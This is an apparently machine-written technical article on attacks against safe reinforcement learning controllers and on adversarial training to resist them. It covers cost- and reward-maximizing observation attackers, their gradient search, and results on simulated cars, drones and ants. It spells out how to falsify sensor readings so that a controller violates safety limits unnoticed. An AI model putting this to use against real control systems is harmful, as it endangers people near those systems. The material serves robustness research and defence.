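# Adversarial training of constrained reinforcement learning policies against observation attacks that raise safety cost

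## Constrained policies and perturbed observations

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a second signal, the cost, under a fixed budget on average. The reward measures progress on a task and the cost counts safety violations. Researchers test the methods mainly on simulated robots, which choose motor commands based on sensor readings of their position and speed. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that simulated cars, drones and walking robots that stayed within their cost budget on accurate readings exceeded it by a wide margin when an attacker slightly falsified those readings. The defence they proposed, adversarial training, exposes the controller to falsified readings while it is learning.

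### The constrained problem

Suppose a car earns reward for driving fast but incurs a cost for speeding. At each time step, its controller reads the state s (position, heading, speed) and picks an action a, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle. The simulator then moves the car to a new state s′ and returns a reward r for the distance covered and a cost c, which is 1 if the car is above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The controller is the policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. In the experiments, it is a small neural network whose output is the centre of a bell curve over actions.

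A constrained Markov decision process collects these ingredients in one list: the states, the actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving from one state to the next, the reward, the cost, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. Strike out the cost and what remains is the ordinary Markov decision process of standard reinforcement learning. Write V_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and V_c(π) for the same sum over costs. The problem is then to

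maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost budget. Liu and colleagues set κ to 5 in all their tasks. Experimenters usually report plain totals per episode, without the discount, so for the car a cost of 5 means five speeding steps in an average episode.

The budget limits the expected cost across episodes, not the cost of any single episode. A car that speeds for 100 steps in one episode out of twenty and never in the other nineteen also has an average cost of 5, so it satisfies the constraint.

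In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) objected to subtracting a fixed penalty for speeding from the reward, because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. The car learns to speed despite the penalty if it is too small, and may learn nothing at all if it is too large. A budget lets the designer state the safety requirement directly and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty.

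The constraint matters only if unsafe behaviour can earn more reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget κ. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because no policy within the budget can earn more than the best one. They also prove that where tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget, V_c(π) = κ. For example, suppose the best permitted policy had an expected cost of 3 against a budget of 5, and a reckless policy earned more reward at an expected cost of 103. A policy that chose at random before each episode, acting recklessly with 2% probability, would have an expected cost of 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 103 = 5. This is within the budget and the expected reward is higher, so the first policy could not have been the best. The argument needs a policy that can store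 the random choice for a whole episode, though Liu and colleagues note that in most environments an ordinary policy can also reach the boundary.

### Critics and PPO-Lagrangian

To improve a policy, the algorithm uses two learned critics to estimate the consequences of actions. The reward critic Q_r(s,a) estimates the future reward if the car takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and the cost critic Q_c(s,a) does the same for cost. Full throttle just under the speed limit should score high on both. Training fits each critic to the condition that the value of a state and action equals the immediate reward (or cost) plus γ times the value of the next state and action.

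Most of the experiments build on one base algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues obtained by joining two existing ideas. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of episodes, estimates for each action how much better it turned out than the policy's average action in the same state, and shifts probability towards the better ones. It clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities to a narrow band around 1, so that one batch cannot move the policy far. The Lagrangian part replaces the constraint with an adjustable penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and turns the problem into

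max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − κ).

The algorithm alternates between the two halves. It improves the policy for the current λ, scoring each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. Then it adjusts λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the standard rule, which compares the mean episode cost J of the latest batch with the budget and never lets the multiplier fall below zero. With a plain gradient step of size η this is

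λ ← max(0, λ + η (J − κ)).

Suppose the step size η is 0.05 and the car averages 25 speeding steps against a budget of 5. One update then raises the multiplier λ from 1 to 2. If the average later falls to 3, λ drops by 0.1 per update, and the penalty for speeding shrinks slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

The multiplier λ tends to oscillate under this rule. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the rule is a form of integral control. Because λ accumulates past violations of the cost limit, it rises for as long as the cost exceeds the limit and is still high after the cost has fallen. They damped the oscillation by adding one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing.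 Liu and colleagues use this version, as does *TCRL* (2026), a more recent adversarial training method. Both also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts the balance towards safety without inflating the size of the updates. Work on the oscillation continues, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, whose form includes the integral and PID versions as special cases.

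λ changes only in response to the cost in the training episodes. If the car had accurate readings in those episodes, λ settles at a value that suits accurate readings, no matter how badly the car would drive on false ones.

### What the attacker can change

An observation attacker is a function ν, placed between the sensors and the policy, that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The policy then draws its action from π(a|ν(s)) instead of π(a|s). The false state must lie in a perturbation set around the true one. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues define this set by a radius ε, under a norm that lets the attacker shift every coordinate of the observation by up to ε at once. The attacker chooses a point in the set according to its objective.

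The perturbation changes only the observation. Liu and colleagues give sensor noise and mistakes in upstream perception software as natural sources of such errors. The car's true position and speed are unchanged, and the simulator uses them to compute the car's motion and its true speed to compute the cost. A false reading therefore does harm only through the action it provokes, and a policy that responds to it exactly as it would to the true reading is unharmed. The usual measure of the difference in response is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two action distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they put their probability on different actions.

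Small errors can still add up to a large cost. Suppose the speed limit is 1.00, the car has learned to hold 0.98, and ε is 0.05. The attacker subtracts 0.05 from the speed reading at every step, so the car initially observes 0.93. It accelerates until the reading returns to 0.98, when its true speed is 1.03. It then incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step of the episode, even though its observed speed is below the limit.

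If a policy's expected safety cost already reaches the limit when its observations are accurate, any observation error that raises that cost breaks the constraint. Such a policy also tends to operate close to the states where violations begin, because it gained extra reward there, so a small error is enough to cause a violation.

### The Run and Circle tasks

Most of the experiments use two tasks from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), an open-source set of simulated environments built on the PyBullet physics engine.

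The Run task adds a road to the speeding car example. The robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target and must stay between two parallel boundaries. It can physically cross them, but each step outside incurs a cost of 1. Each step above a robot-specific speed limit also incurs a cost of 1, so a single step can cost 2.

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle, with the most reward on the circle itself. It incurs a safety cost of 1 for each step on which its sideways position x exceeds a limit. The safe zone is a strip narrower than the circle, so following the whole circle takes the robot outside the zone on both sides. For a closely related version of the task, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) describes the best permitted path as running along line segments. In videos on the project page for *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational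 Perturbations*, a car with no special defence stays inside the zone when its readings are accurate or randomly noisy, but crosses the boundary under attacks designed to make it do so.

Temptation is strong in both tasks, especially Run. Gronauer trained an algorithm that ignores cost, and on Run its car incurred a cost about 19 times the budget. A Lagrangian method that kept the car within budget earned 23% as much reward. On Circle, the algorithm that ignores cost incurred about 5 times the budget, and the Lagrangian method earned 76% as much reward.

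Liu and colleagues trained a four-wheeled car, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged "ant" on each task. They varied the settings by robot, using a larger radius for the car because its tasks are easier to learn.

| Robot | Body-state readings | Action dimensions | Radius ε | Steps per episode (Run) | Steps per episode (Circle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 2 | 0.05 | 200 | 300 |
| Drone | 17 | 4 | 0.025 | 100 | 300 |
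| Ant | 33 | 8 | 0.025 | 200 | 300 |

Costs from different papers are not directly comparable, even on tasks with the same name, because budgets and episode lengths can differ. Gronauer's default budget is 25, for example, with episodes of 500 steps for the car and the drone and 1,000 for the ant. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Gronauer's environments as shorter and more straightforward than those in Safety-Gymnasium, so they are a modest test of a defence.

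### Judging a defence

The quality of a defence depends on three measures: the reward the policy earns on accurate readings (unattacked reward), the cost it incurs on accurate readings (unattacked cost), and the cost it incurs when an attacker alters the readings (cost under attack).

Evaluations have to include reward as well as cost, because a policy can be safe by doing nothing. One of the defended drones in Liu and colleagues' Run experiments had zero cost under all three attacks in their main comparison, but it earned a reward of only 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended drone. They count any policy that earns less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward as a failure and leave it out of the safety ranking. Among policies that perform the task, cost takes priority over reward. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks its constraint below every policy that satisfies it,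 whatever their rewards.

Liu and colleagues define an attack as effective if it raises expected cost at all, but the constraint only requires cost to stay within the budget κ. A policy whose cost rises from 0 to 4 under attack still satisfies the constraint if κ is 5. Total cost can also mislead when an attack shortens the episode. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that an attack that ends the episode early by making the robot fail can lower total cost while doing more damage, so it also reports violations per step.

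A low cost without an attack is very weak evidence of a low cost under attack. On the Run task, the undefended car had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 when unattacked, but an attacker that maximizes cost, at a radius of 0.05, raised its cost to 184 in an episode of 200 steps. The unattacked car had used almost none of its cost budget of 5, so the argument about policies that use their whole budget cannot explain the increase by itself. (The undefended policies in all six tasks had unattacked costs below 5, from 0 for the drone on Run to 4.55 for the drone on Circle.) A likelier explanation is that the cost signal is 0 up to the speed limit and 1 immediately above it. A car can stay just below the limit for an entire episode without incurring any cost, and training probably leaves it there because more speed means more reward.

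## How cost-aware attackers choose a perturbation

An attacker who may shift each reading by up to ε has many false observations to choose from, and some raise cost far more than others. On the Run task, random noise raised the undefended car's average cost to 17, while a cost-maximizing attacker raised it to 184 with the same ε. The targeted attackers use the reward critic and the cost critic to find their false readings.

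### Maximum cost and maximum reward

Liu and colleagues define two cost-aware attackers. Let π∘ν denote the policy π acting on the readings that the attacker ν supplies. The maximum-cost (MC) attacker chooses ν to maximize the expected cost V_c(π∘ν), and the maximum-reward (MR) attacker chooses ν to maximize the expected reward V_r(π∘ν). The MR attacker can also make a car less safe, because on the Run task more reward means more speed.

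Choosing false readings is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the false observation and its reward is the victim's cost (or the victim's reward, for MR). A problem of this kind has a best strategy that makes one fixed choice in each state, so neither attacker can gain by randomizing. Solving it exactly would take a separate round of training against every policy. Liu and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only the policy and its critics:

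ν_MC(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximizes E[Q_c(s, a)], with a drawn from π(·|s̃)

ν_MR(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximizes E[Q_r(s, a)], with a drawn from π(·|s̃)

B(s) is the perturbation set around the true state s. For each observation s̃ in B(s), the MC attacker uses the cost critic to estimate the cost of taking, in state s, the actions the policy would choose on seeing s̃. It then picks the observation with the highest estimated cost.

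The shortcut doesn't account for later attacks, because Q_c(s, a) estimates future cost as if all later readings were accurate, although the attacker will falsify the next one too. An ideal attacker would plan ahead, for instance by gradually steering a car towards a boundary that no single false reading could make it cross.

### The gradient search

B(s) contains infinitely many observations, so the attacker cannot try them all. It searches by following gradients:

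1. Start at the true observation, s⁰ = s.
2. Compute the policy's action at the current candidate, π(sᵏ), and the critic's value for that action in the true state, Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ)).
3. Compute how this value changes with each coordinate of the candidate, and take a small step of size η in the direction that raises it.
4. If the step leaves the allowed set, project the candidate back onto it. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, this means clipping each one to within ε of its true value.
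5. Repeat from step 2, and stop early once both the critic's value and the candidate have almost stopped changing.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

sᵏ⁺¹ = Proj[sᵏ + η ∇Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))],

where the gradient is taken with respect to sᵏ, and Q is Q_c for the MC attacker and Q_r for the MR attacker. (Liu and colleagues print this step with a minus sign, which would minimize Q. Maximizing it takes a plus.)

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how the critic's predicted cost changes with the action and how the policy's action changes with the observation. The critic and policy are both neural networks, so backpropagation can compute this product. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard training algorithm, uses nearly the same calculation to improve a policy, but it adjusts the policy's weights rather than the observation. Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 steps per attack,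 though they report that the search converges within a few iterations and takes under 10 milliseconds.

In the version of the Run task used in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the car's speed limit is 1.5. Suppose the policy keeps the speed reading at 1.49, accelerating when it is lower and braking when it is higher, and suppose ε is 0.05. The allowed readings then run from 1.44 to 1.54. Accelerating raises the predicted cost, and a lower reading makes the policy accelerate, so the gradient points towards lower readings. With steps of 0.02, the candidate moves from 1.49 to 1.47, 1.45 and then 1.43, which the projection clips to 1.44. The next step also ends at 1.44, and the search stops.

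The attacker repeats this search at every time step. As in the earlier speeding example, the car settles above the limit, this time at a true speed of 1.54.

The measured attack on the car looks much like the example. MC and MR gave almost identical costs, 184.0 and 184.1 in a 200-step episode, and these varied very little between episodes. The car probably spends the other 16 steps reaching the limit from its starting speed. The car's reward also rose by 11%, whereas driving at 1.54 instead of 1.49 would cover only 3% more distance. The real attacker can shift all of the car's readings at once, which may be how it pushed the car further past the limit than in the example.

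### Why the critic uses the true state

During the search, the attacker feeds the false observation only to the policy and evaluates the critic at the true state s⁰. Liu and colleagues explain that the critic may be unreliable on states that did not appear in training, and that evaluating it at the true state makes the optimization more stable.

Another reason to give the critic the car's true state is that the harm done by an action depends on that state, which the attack leaves unchanged. If the attacker instead maximized Q_c(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)), with the false reading in both places, a reading of 1.54 would probably score high, because the critic has learned that cars above the limit incur cost. But the policy brakes when it reads 1.54, which would make the real car safer, so the search would have failed to find an observation that provokes a dangerous action.

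### Why raising reward can raise cost

The case for the MR attacker rests on tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best policy within the cost budget κ and so must exceed that budget. An attacked policy π∘ν is itself a policy, because it also maps true states to actions, though it does so through a false observation. If the MR attacker raises the reward of the best permitted policy π* by any amount, so that V_r(π*∘ν) > V_r(π*), the attacked policy earns more reward than every permitted policy. Its expected cost must therefore exceed κ, even though the attacker doesn't use the cost critic.

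That inequality holds only if the perturbation set contains false readings that make the policy earn more than it did on accurate ones. If ε is too small for that, the argument doesn't guarantee that the attack pushes the cost above κ. It also gives no guarantee for a suboptimal policy, and trained policies are generally suboptimal. In the speed example, a cautious car that holds a reading of 1.40 would drive at 1.45 under the attack, earning more reward without breaking the limit. Even when the argument does guarantee a cost above κ, it doesn't establish how far above.

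Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker that minimizes reward. On the four tasks where they report the results, the undefended policies lost 12% to 64% of their reward, but their average cost never rose above 1.2. An attacker that slows the car down keeps it away from the speed limit. This is why attacks designed to reduce reward in standard reinforcement learning can be nearly harmless to safety.

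High reward also helps an attack go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the policy earns at least as much reward under attack as without it. They argue that operators can easily monitor task measures such as speed or distance to the goal, while safety signals may stay at zero until a collision. They also argue that an alarm for unusually high reward would be hard to set, because it is difficult to decide how early a vehicle must arrive to look suspicious, whereas failing to arrive on time is clearly abnormal.

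### Attackers that ignore cost

The simplest comparison is random noise, which draws each false reading uniformly from the allowed range. It needs no knowledge of the policy.

The maximum action difference (MAD) attacker comes from standard reinforcement learning. It picks the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most, as measured by the KL divergence:

ν_MAD(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximizes KL(π(·|s̃) ‖ π(·|s)).

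In these experiments, the bell curve over actions has a mean μ that depends on the observation and a width σ that does not, so the divergence reduces to half the sum of ((μ(s̃) − μ(s))/σ)² over the action coordinates. Squaring removes the direction of the difference. In the speed example, a false reading of 1.44 makes the car accelerate and a false reading of 1.54 makes it brake equally hard. MAD gives both the same score, even though braking makes the car safer and lowers its reward.

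(The MAD search adds random noise to each gradient step. At the true observation the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero as well and a search without noise would never leave its starting point.)

Liu and colleagues also built a stronger version, adaptive MAD (AMAD), which applies MAD only in states where the estimated future cost V_c(s) is above a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold selects the 10% of states with the highest estimates. They reason that a disturbance far from any boundary mostly just delays the robot, while the same disturbance next to a boundary may push it across.

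### Results on undefended policies

Liu and colleagues ran all five attackers against the same undefended PPO-Lagrangian policies. Each cell below gives the average reward and then the average cost, over five training runs with 50 episodes each. The cost budget is 5.

| Robot and task | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
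| Drone, Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

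MC and MR push the cost far over the budget on all six tasks. MAD leaves it within the budget on three of them, and for the car it does less harm than random noise. On Circle, MAD cuts the car's reward by 60%, but the average cost stays just under 5. The project page's video of this attack shows the car performing the task badly but staying inside the safe zone. Liu and colleagues suggest that losing reward may itself keep a robot away from risky states. The car can no longer follow the circle properly, so it seldom reaches the parts that lie outside the zone.

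The drone results do not fit this account. MAD raised the drone's cost to 48 on Run and 42 on Circle, and no other attacker raised it as high on Circle. A flying robot is harder to keep stable than a car, so a large disturbance in any direction may be enough to cause a violation. AMAD also improves on MAD less consistently than Liu and colleagues claim. It raised cost much more than MAD did for the car on Circle, but for the drone on Run the cost was only 1.8 under AMAD, compared with 48 under MAD.

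The claim that MR is stealthy holds on four of the six tasks. On the other two, Circle with the car and Circle with the drone, the attack was meant to raise reward but lowered it by 34% and 83%, respectively. The argument about tempting policies cannot explain the violations on these two tasks because it applies only when the attack raises reward. Cost still rose, probably because false readings chosen for short-term reward pull the robot off the path it learned.

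Total cost may also understate the damage to the drone on Circle, if the attacks cut its episodes short. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* applied a different attack to an undefended drone on this task. As the attack radius grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and violations per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26. The drone's low rewards under MC and MR are consistent with episodes ending early.

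Similar contrasts appear when several policies control one system. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) falsified the readings of some policies in teams of six on a simulated hand-manipulation task. One team, trained with a multi-agent form of PPO-Lagrangian, had zero cost when unattacked. With three members under attack, its cost stayed at zero under random noise and MAD but rose to 9.4 under MR and 18.6 under MC, while its reward rose slightly under both MR and MC. On a simulated running task, however, attacks guided by the reward critic caused more cost than those guided by the cost critic, so neither critic is the better guide on every task.

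### Mixed attackers

A mixed attacker looks for actions with both high cost and high reward. Liu and colleagues tested one that maximizes w × Q_c + (1 − w) × Q_r. For the car on Circle, weights w of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 gave average costs of 85, 78 and 75, with standard deviations of 36 to 41. On Run, the cost was about 184 for all three weights. They saw no clear trend in which weight made the attack strongest.

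*TCRL* gives the reward term the opposite sign. Its attacker considers the actions that the policy could produce from some allowed false reading, and chooses the one that minimizes

Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a), with λ < 1.

The attacker minimizes predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, so it seeks low reward and high cost. These aims conflict on a tempting task, where unsafe actions can earn more reward. Suppose λ is 0.5 and full throttle would add 10 to the predicted reward and 15 to the predicted cost. The objective would change by 10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5, so the attacker would reject full throttle. If full throttle instead added 30 to the predicted cost, the change would be 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the attacker would accept it. In general, the attacker chooses a rewarding but unsafe action only if the added cost is more than 1/λ times the added reward, which is twice the added reward in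 this example.

*TCRL* tested this attacker on undefended policies for a ball and a car. The mixed attacker lowered reward on all four tasks, whereas MC raised it on all four. MC caused far more cost for the car, 282 against 31 on Run and 26 against 3 on Circle. For the ball, the two caused about equal cost on Circle (76 and 75), but the mixed attacker caused far more on Run, 242 against 11. *TCRL* calls its attacker "worst-case", but its effect on cost does not fit that name in most of these tasks. The attacker also couples its perturbations from one step to the next, which changes what it can do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward term.

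### Where the attackers are weak

By definition, the ideal MC attacker causes the most expected cost possible at a given radius. Yet in the main comparison, MR caused more than twice as much cost as MC for the car on Circle (89 against 39) and nearly twice as much for the ant on Run. The practical MC attacker must therefore have missed much stronger attacks on those tasks. Its short-sighted formula and errors in the cost critic may each have contributed. To explain why the mixed weights showed no trend, Liu and colleagues wrote that performance probably depends heavily on how well each critic has learned, and that the more accurate critic should get the larger weight.

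A larger radius should never weaken an ideal attacker, because the larger set contains every false reading in the smaller one. But Zhu and colleagues found that a larger radius sometimes weakened their critic-based attacks, which were strongest at about 0.06 when they targeted two or three of the policies. Such a result suggests an imperfect search or critic.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* presents an attack that uses no critic and works from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. It learns a score that separates the states in those episodes from the states a partly trained policy visits, then chooses false readings that should lead to states unlike the safe ones. Across five undefended policies at three radii each, it caused more cost than both MC and MR in 7 of the 15 cases.

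Even an accurate critic gives the search little guidance if it is nearly flat, meaning that the predicted cost hardly changes with the action. The gradient is then close to zero and its direction carries little information. The candidate barely moves, the early-stopping test succeeds almost at once, and the attacker returns something close to the true observation. A nearly flat cost critic hampered an attack of this kind on a physical robot, where the gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

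Cost data can be scarce because a safe policy rarely violates its constraints. For the car on Run, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* found violations on only 0.04% to 0.06% of steps. A safety score learned from a car's own safe episodes failed to guide attacks on that car. Attacks guided by scores learned from a different car's episodes raised the cost from 5 to 102 in one case and from 0 to 130 in another. A cost critic fitted only to a finished policy's episodes would face the same shortage of violations. Liu and colleagues fit their critic to stored steps from past training, which probably include early violations, and their MC attack on this task was about as damaging as an attack can be.

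Both MC and MR need the weights of the policy and of a critic because their search computes gradients through both. Zhu and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that an outside attacker could train substitute models or estimate the gradients from queries. Someone using the attackers to train a defence doesn't need these workarounds if they already have the policy and both critics.

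## Training the policy on attacked observations

During adversarial training, an attacker alters the sensor readings that the policy receives. The policy acts on these false readings, but the simulator computes the safety cost from the violations its actions actually cause. The algorithm otherwise treats the task as an ordinary constrained problem. Liu and colleagues call their version ADV-PPOL(MC) or ADV-PPOL(MR), depending on the attacker.

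In the earlier speeding example, an attacker lowered every reading by 0.05, so a car aiming for 0.98 drove at 1.03, over the limit of 1.00. The training data include the safety cost of that speeding only if the attacker is present during training. The cost then appears in every episode, and the algorithm makes the car accelerate less at readings just below 0.98. The car may settle at a reading of 0.93, which keeps its true speed at 0.98. When the readings are accurate, the same car drives at 0.93 and earns less reward.

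### The objective

Ideally, the policy would stay within budget whatever the attacker does:

maximize V_r(π∘ν) subject to V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every allowed attacker ν.

This is a separate constraint for each of infinitely many attackers, but the true MC attacker can stand in for all of them, because none causes a higher expected cost. With one attacker and a Lagrange multiplier, the problem becomes

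max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V_r(π∘ν) − λ (V_c(π∘ν) − κ).

The objective is the same as in PPO-Lagrangian, except that π∘ν replaces π. This is a large change because the attacker ν depends on the policy, so the most damaging false readings may change each time the policy improves.

The formula also uses the same attacker for the reward and for the cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the worst attacker for reward need not be the worst for the constraint, so a method that alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier against a single attacker may fail. Its adversary acts on the environment rather than on observations, but the same conflict arises with the speeding car. The attacker that reduces reward the most slows the car down, while the one that causes the most violations speeds it up.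 Training against MC alone is defensible if safety comes first, but it doesn't protect against an attacker that makes the car drive very slowly.

### One training iteration

Liu and colleagues repeat the steps below 100 times for the car on Run and 800 times for the ant on Circle. The numbers here are for the car.

1. The policy drives for 40,000 steps, which is 200 episodes of 200 steps. At every step the attacker searches for a false reading ν(s), and the policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)).
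2. The simulator applies the action to the true state. The algorithm records the true reward and the true cost.
3. PPO-Lagrangian takes 80 optimization steps on this batch to improve the policy.
4. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ, using the cost measured under attack.
5. The algorithm updates two extra critics, Q_r and Q_c, which only the attacker uses.
6. The radius ε grows a little, unless it has already reached its final value, and the attacker switches to the new policy and critics.

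Because of step 4, λ keeps rising until the policy is within budget under attack, instead of settling at a value that suits accurate readings.

In step 3, the policy update has to use the false readings. Suppose the car's true speed is 0.98, the attacker shows it 0.93, and the car accelerates over the limit. The reading of 0.93 produced the mistake, so the update should make acceleration less likely at that reading. An update at the true state would instead change the car's response to a reading of 0.98, which it did not receive on that step. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this choice in reinforcement learning without a cost constraint and found that performance was worse when they trained the policy and its advantage estimates on true states instead of false ones. Liu and colleagues also update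 the policy on the false readings, though their pseudocode fits PPO's value function to the true states.

Step 6 does not train the attacker, because the MC and MR attackers have no weights of their own. The same gradient search produces different false observations when the policy and critics change.

### The extra critics

PPO normally learns a value function V(s), the expected future reward or cost from a state, and uses it to judge how well the actions in the latest batch turned out. This is enough to improve a policy, but an attacker needs to know how the predicted cost would change if the car accelerated slightly harder than it did. That requires a critic that takes the action as input, Q_c(s,a), rather than V(s), which depends only on the state. The gradient of Q_c with respect to the action gives the attacker the direction in which to push the action to raise the predicted cost.

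The algorithm therefore trains both critics separately, on a replay buffer of steps stored from earlier iterations. For each stored step it reduces the squared difference between Q_c(s,a) and the target

c + γ Q′_c(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the policy π,

and does the same for reward. Q′_c is a copy of the critic that follows the original slowly, which stops the target from moving every time the critic does. Old steps remain usable because the target only needs to know what happened after action a in state s. It doesn't matter that an attacker provoked the action, or that an earlier version of the policy took it.

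The critic leaves out later attacks because the next action a′ comes from π, not π∘ν. PPO's own value function is trained on episodes in which the attacks continue, so the algorithm has two different estimates of future cost.

### Why the radius grows during training

Training starts with a small radius and increases it linearly to the final one. Liu and colleagues explain that a strong attacker at the start may prevent the policy from exploring and so corrupt the training, and that the gradual increase keeps the policy from becoming too conservative early on. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which a learner starts on easy tasks and moves to harder ones.

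The multiplier λ probably adds to the danger. Under full attack, a policy early in training would exceed its cost budget in most episodes, and λ would keep rising while it did. Once the cost penalty outweighs any reward the policy can get, the easiest way to improve the objective is to stand still, because a stationary car doesn't speed or leave the road. But it also collects no data from which to learn safe driving. If the attack radius starts small, the car can first learn to drive near the limit and then learn to keep a wider margin.

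The schedule's contribution is unknown because Liu and colleagues report no run that used the full radius from the beginning. Untrained critics also make the attacker weaker at first, because their gradients carry little information about cost.

### Evaluating a policy under a fixed attacker

The theory behind the method starts with a modest question, which is whether the algorithm can estimate the reward and cost of a policy that acts on false readings. Liu and colleagues prove that it can if the attacker stays fixed. Take any guess V at the future cost of every state, and replace it with

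(TV)(s) = the expected value of c + γ V(s′), with a drawn from π(·|ν(s)) and s′ from p(·|s,a).

They show that this operation T is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after applying T, because the immediate cost cancels and only the difference at the next state remains, multiplied by γ. Repeating the operation therefore brings any initial guess to the true cost under attack. In the experiments γ is 0.995, so an error bound of 10 falls to 9.95 after one pass over all states and halves in about 138 passes. The same proof works for reward.

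The result is unsurprising because a fixed attacker and a policy together are just another policy in the same simulator. It shows that false readings don't prevent the value estimates from converging, but only for exact updates over a table of states, while the experiments use neural networks and sampled data. It also doesn't cover policy improvement or an attacker that changes after every improvement. For the full procedure, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with suitable learning rates and bounded noise, the policy and the multiplier converge to a local optimum. It isn't obvious that this holds when the attacker keeps adapting to the policy.

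### What training against MC or MR would guarantee

Suppose training produces a policy π′ with V_c(π′∘ν_MC) ≤ κ, where ν_MC is the true cost-maximizing attacker for that policy. Then π′ is within budget under every attacker with the same radius, because none of them can cause more expected cost than ν_MC.

This guarantee is strong because it covers any attack within the radius, including random faults, MAD attacks and attacks not yet invented, so nobody has to predict which one the policy will face. It holds only if the attacker is the true maximizer for the finished policy, not for an earlier version, and if the policy meets the budget. The Lagrangian method pushes the policy toward the budget but doesn't ensure that the policy meets it. The guarantee also doesn't hold for a larger radius.

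For MR, the corresponding guarantee is weaker. Suppose π′ is within budget under the true reward-maximizing attacker. The attacked policy π′∘ν_MR then counts as a permitted policy, so it can't earn more than the best permitted policy π*. Every other attacker leaves π′ with at most as much reward as MR does, which gives

V_r(π′∘ν) ≤ V_r(π′∘ν_MR) ≤ V_r(π*) for every allowed ν.

In the terminology of Liu and colleagues, no attack can turn π′ into a tempting policy, meaning one that earns more reward than the best policy within the safety budget. But π′ can still be unsafe under attack. Suppose the best permitted policy earns a reward of 100 within a cost budget of 5. Under MR, the trained policy earns 95 at a cost of 4, so it meets the condition. Under another attack, it drifts off the road and earns 60 at a cost of 50. The guarantee still holds because 60 is less than 100, even though the cost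 is ten times the budget.

Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of MR training more loosely, as keeping the policy at a safe distance from tempting policies. That may be most of the protection a policy needs on tasks where nearly all violations come from pursuing reward, as with speeding. It may not be enough to keep a car on the road, since a car can leave the road without earning extra reward.

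### Why the practical attacker breaks the guarantee

Both guarantees assume an attacker that is an exact maximizer. The practical attackers would not be exact maximizers even with a perfect critic and a perfect search, because their formula leaves out later attacks.

A two-step example shows how much this can matter. The cost budget is 2, and the attacker can show the policy one of two false readings at the first step:

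| False reading at step 1 | Cost at step 2 if the attacks stop | Cost at step 2 if the attacks continue |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 10 |

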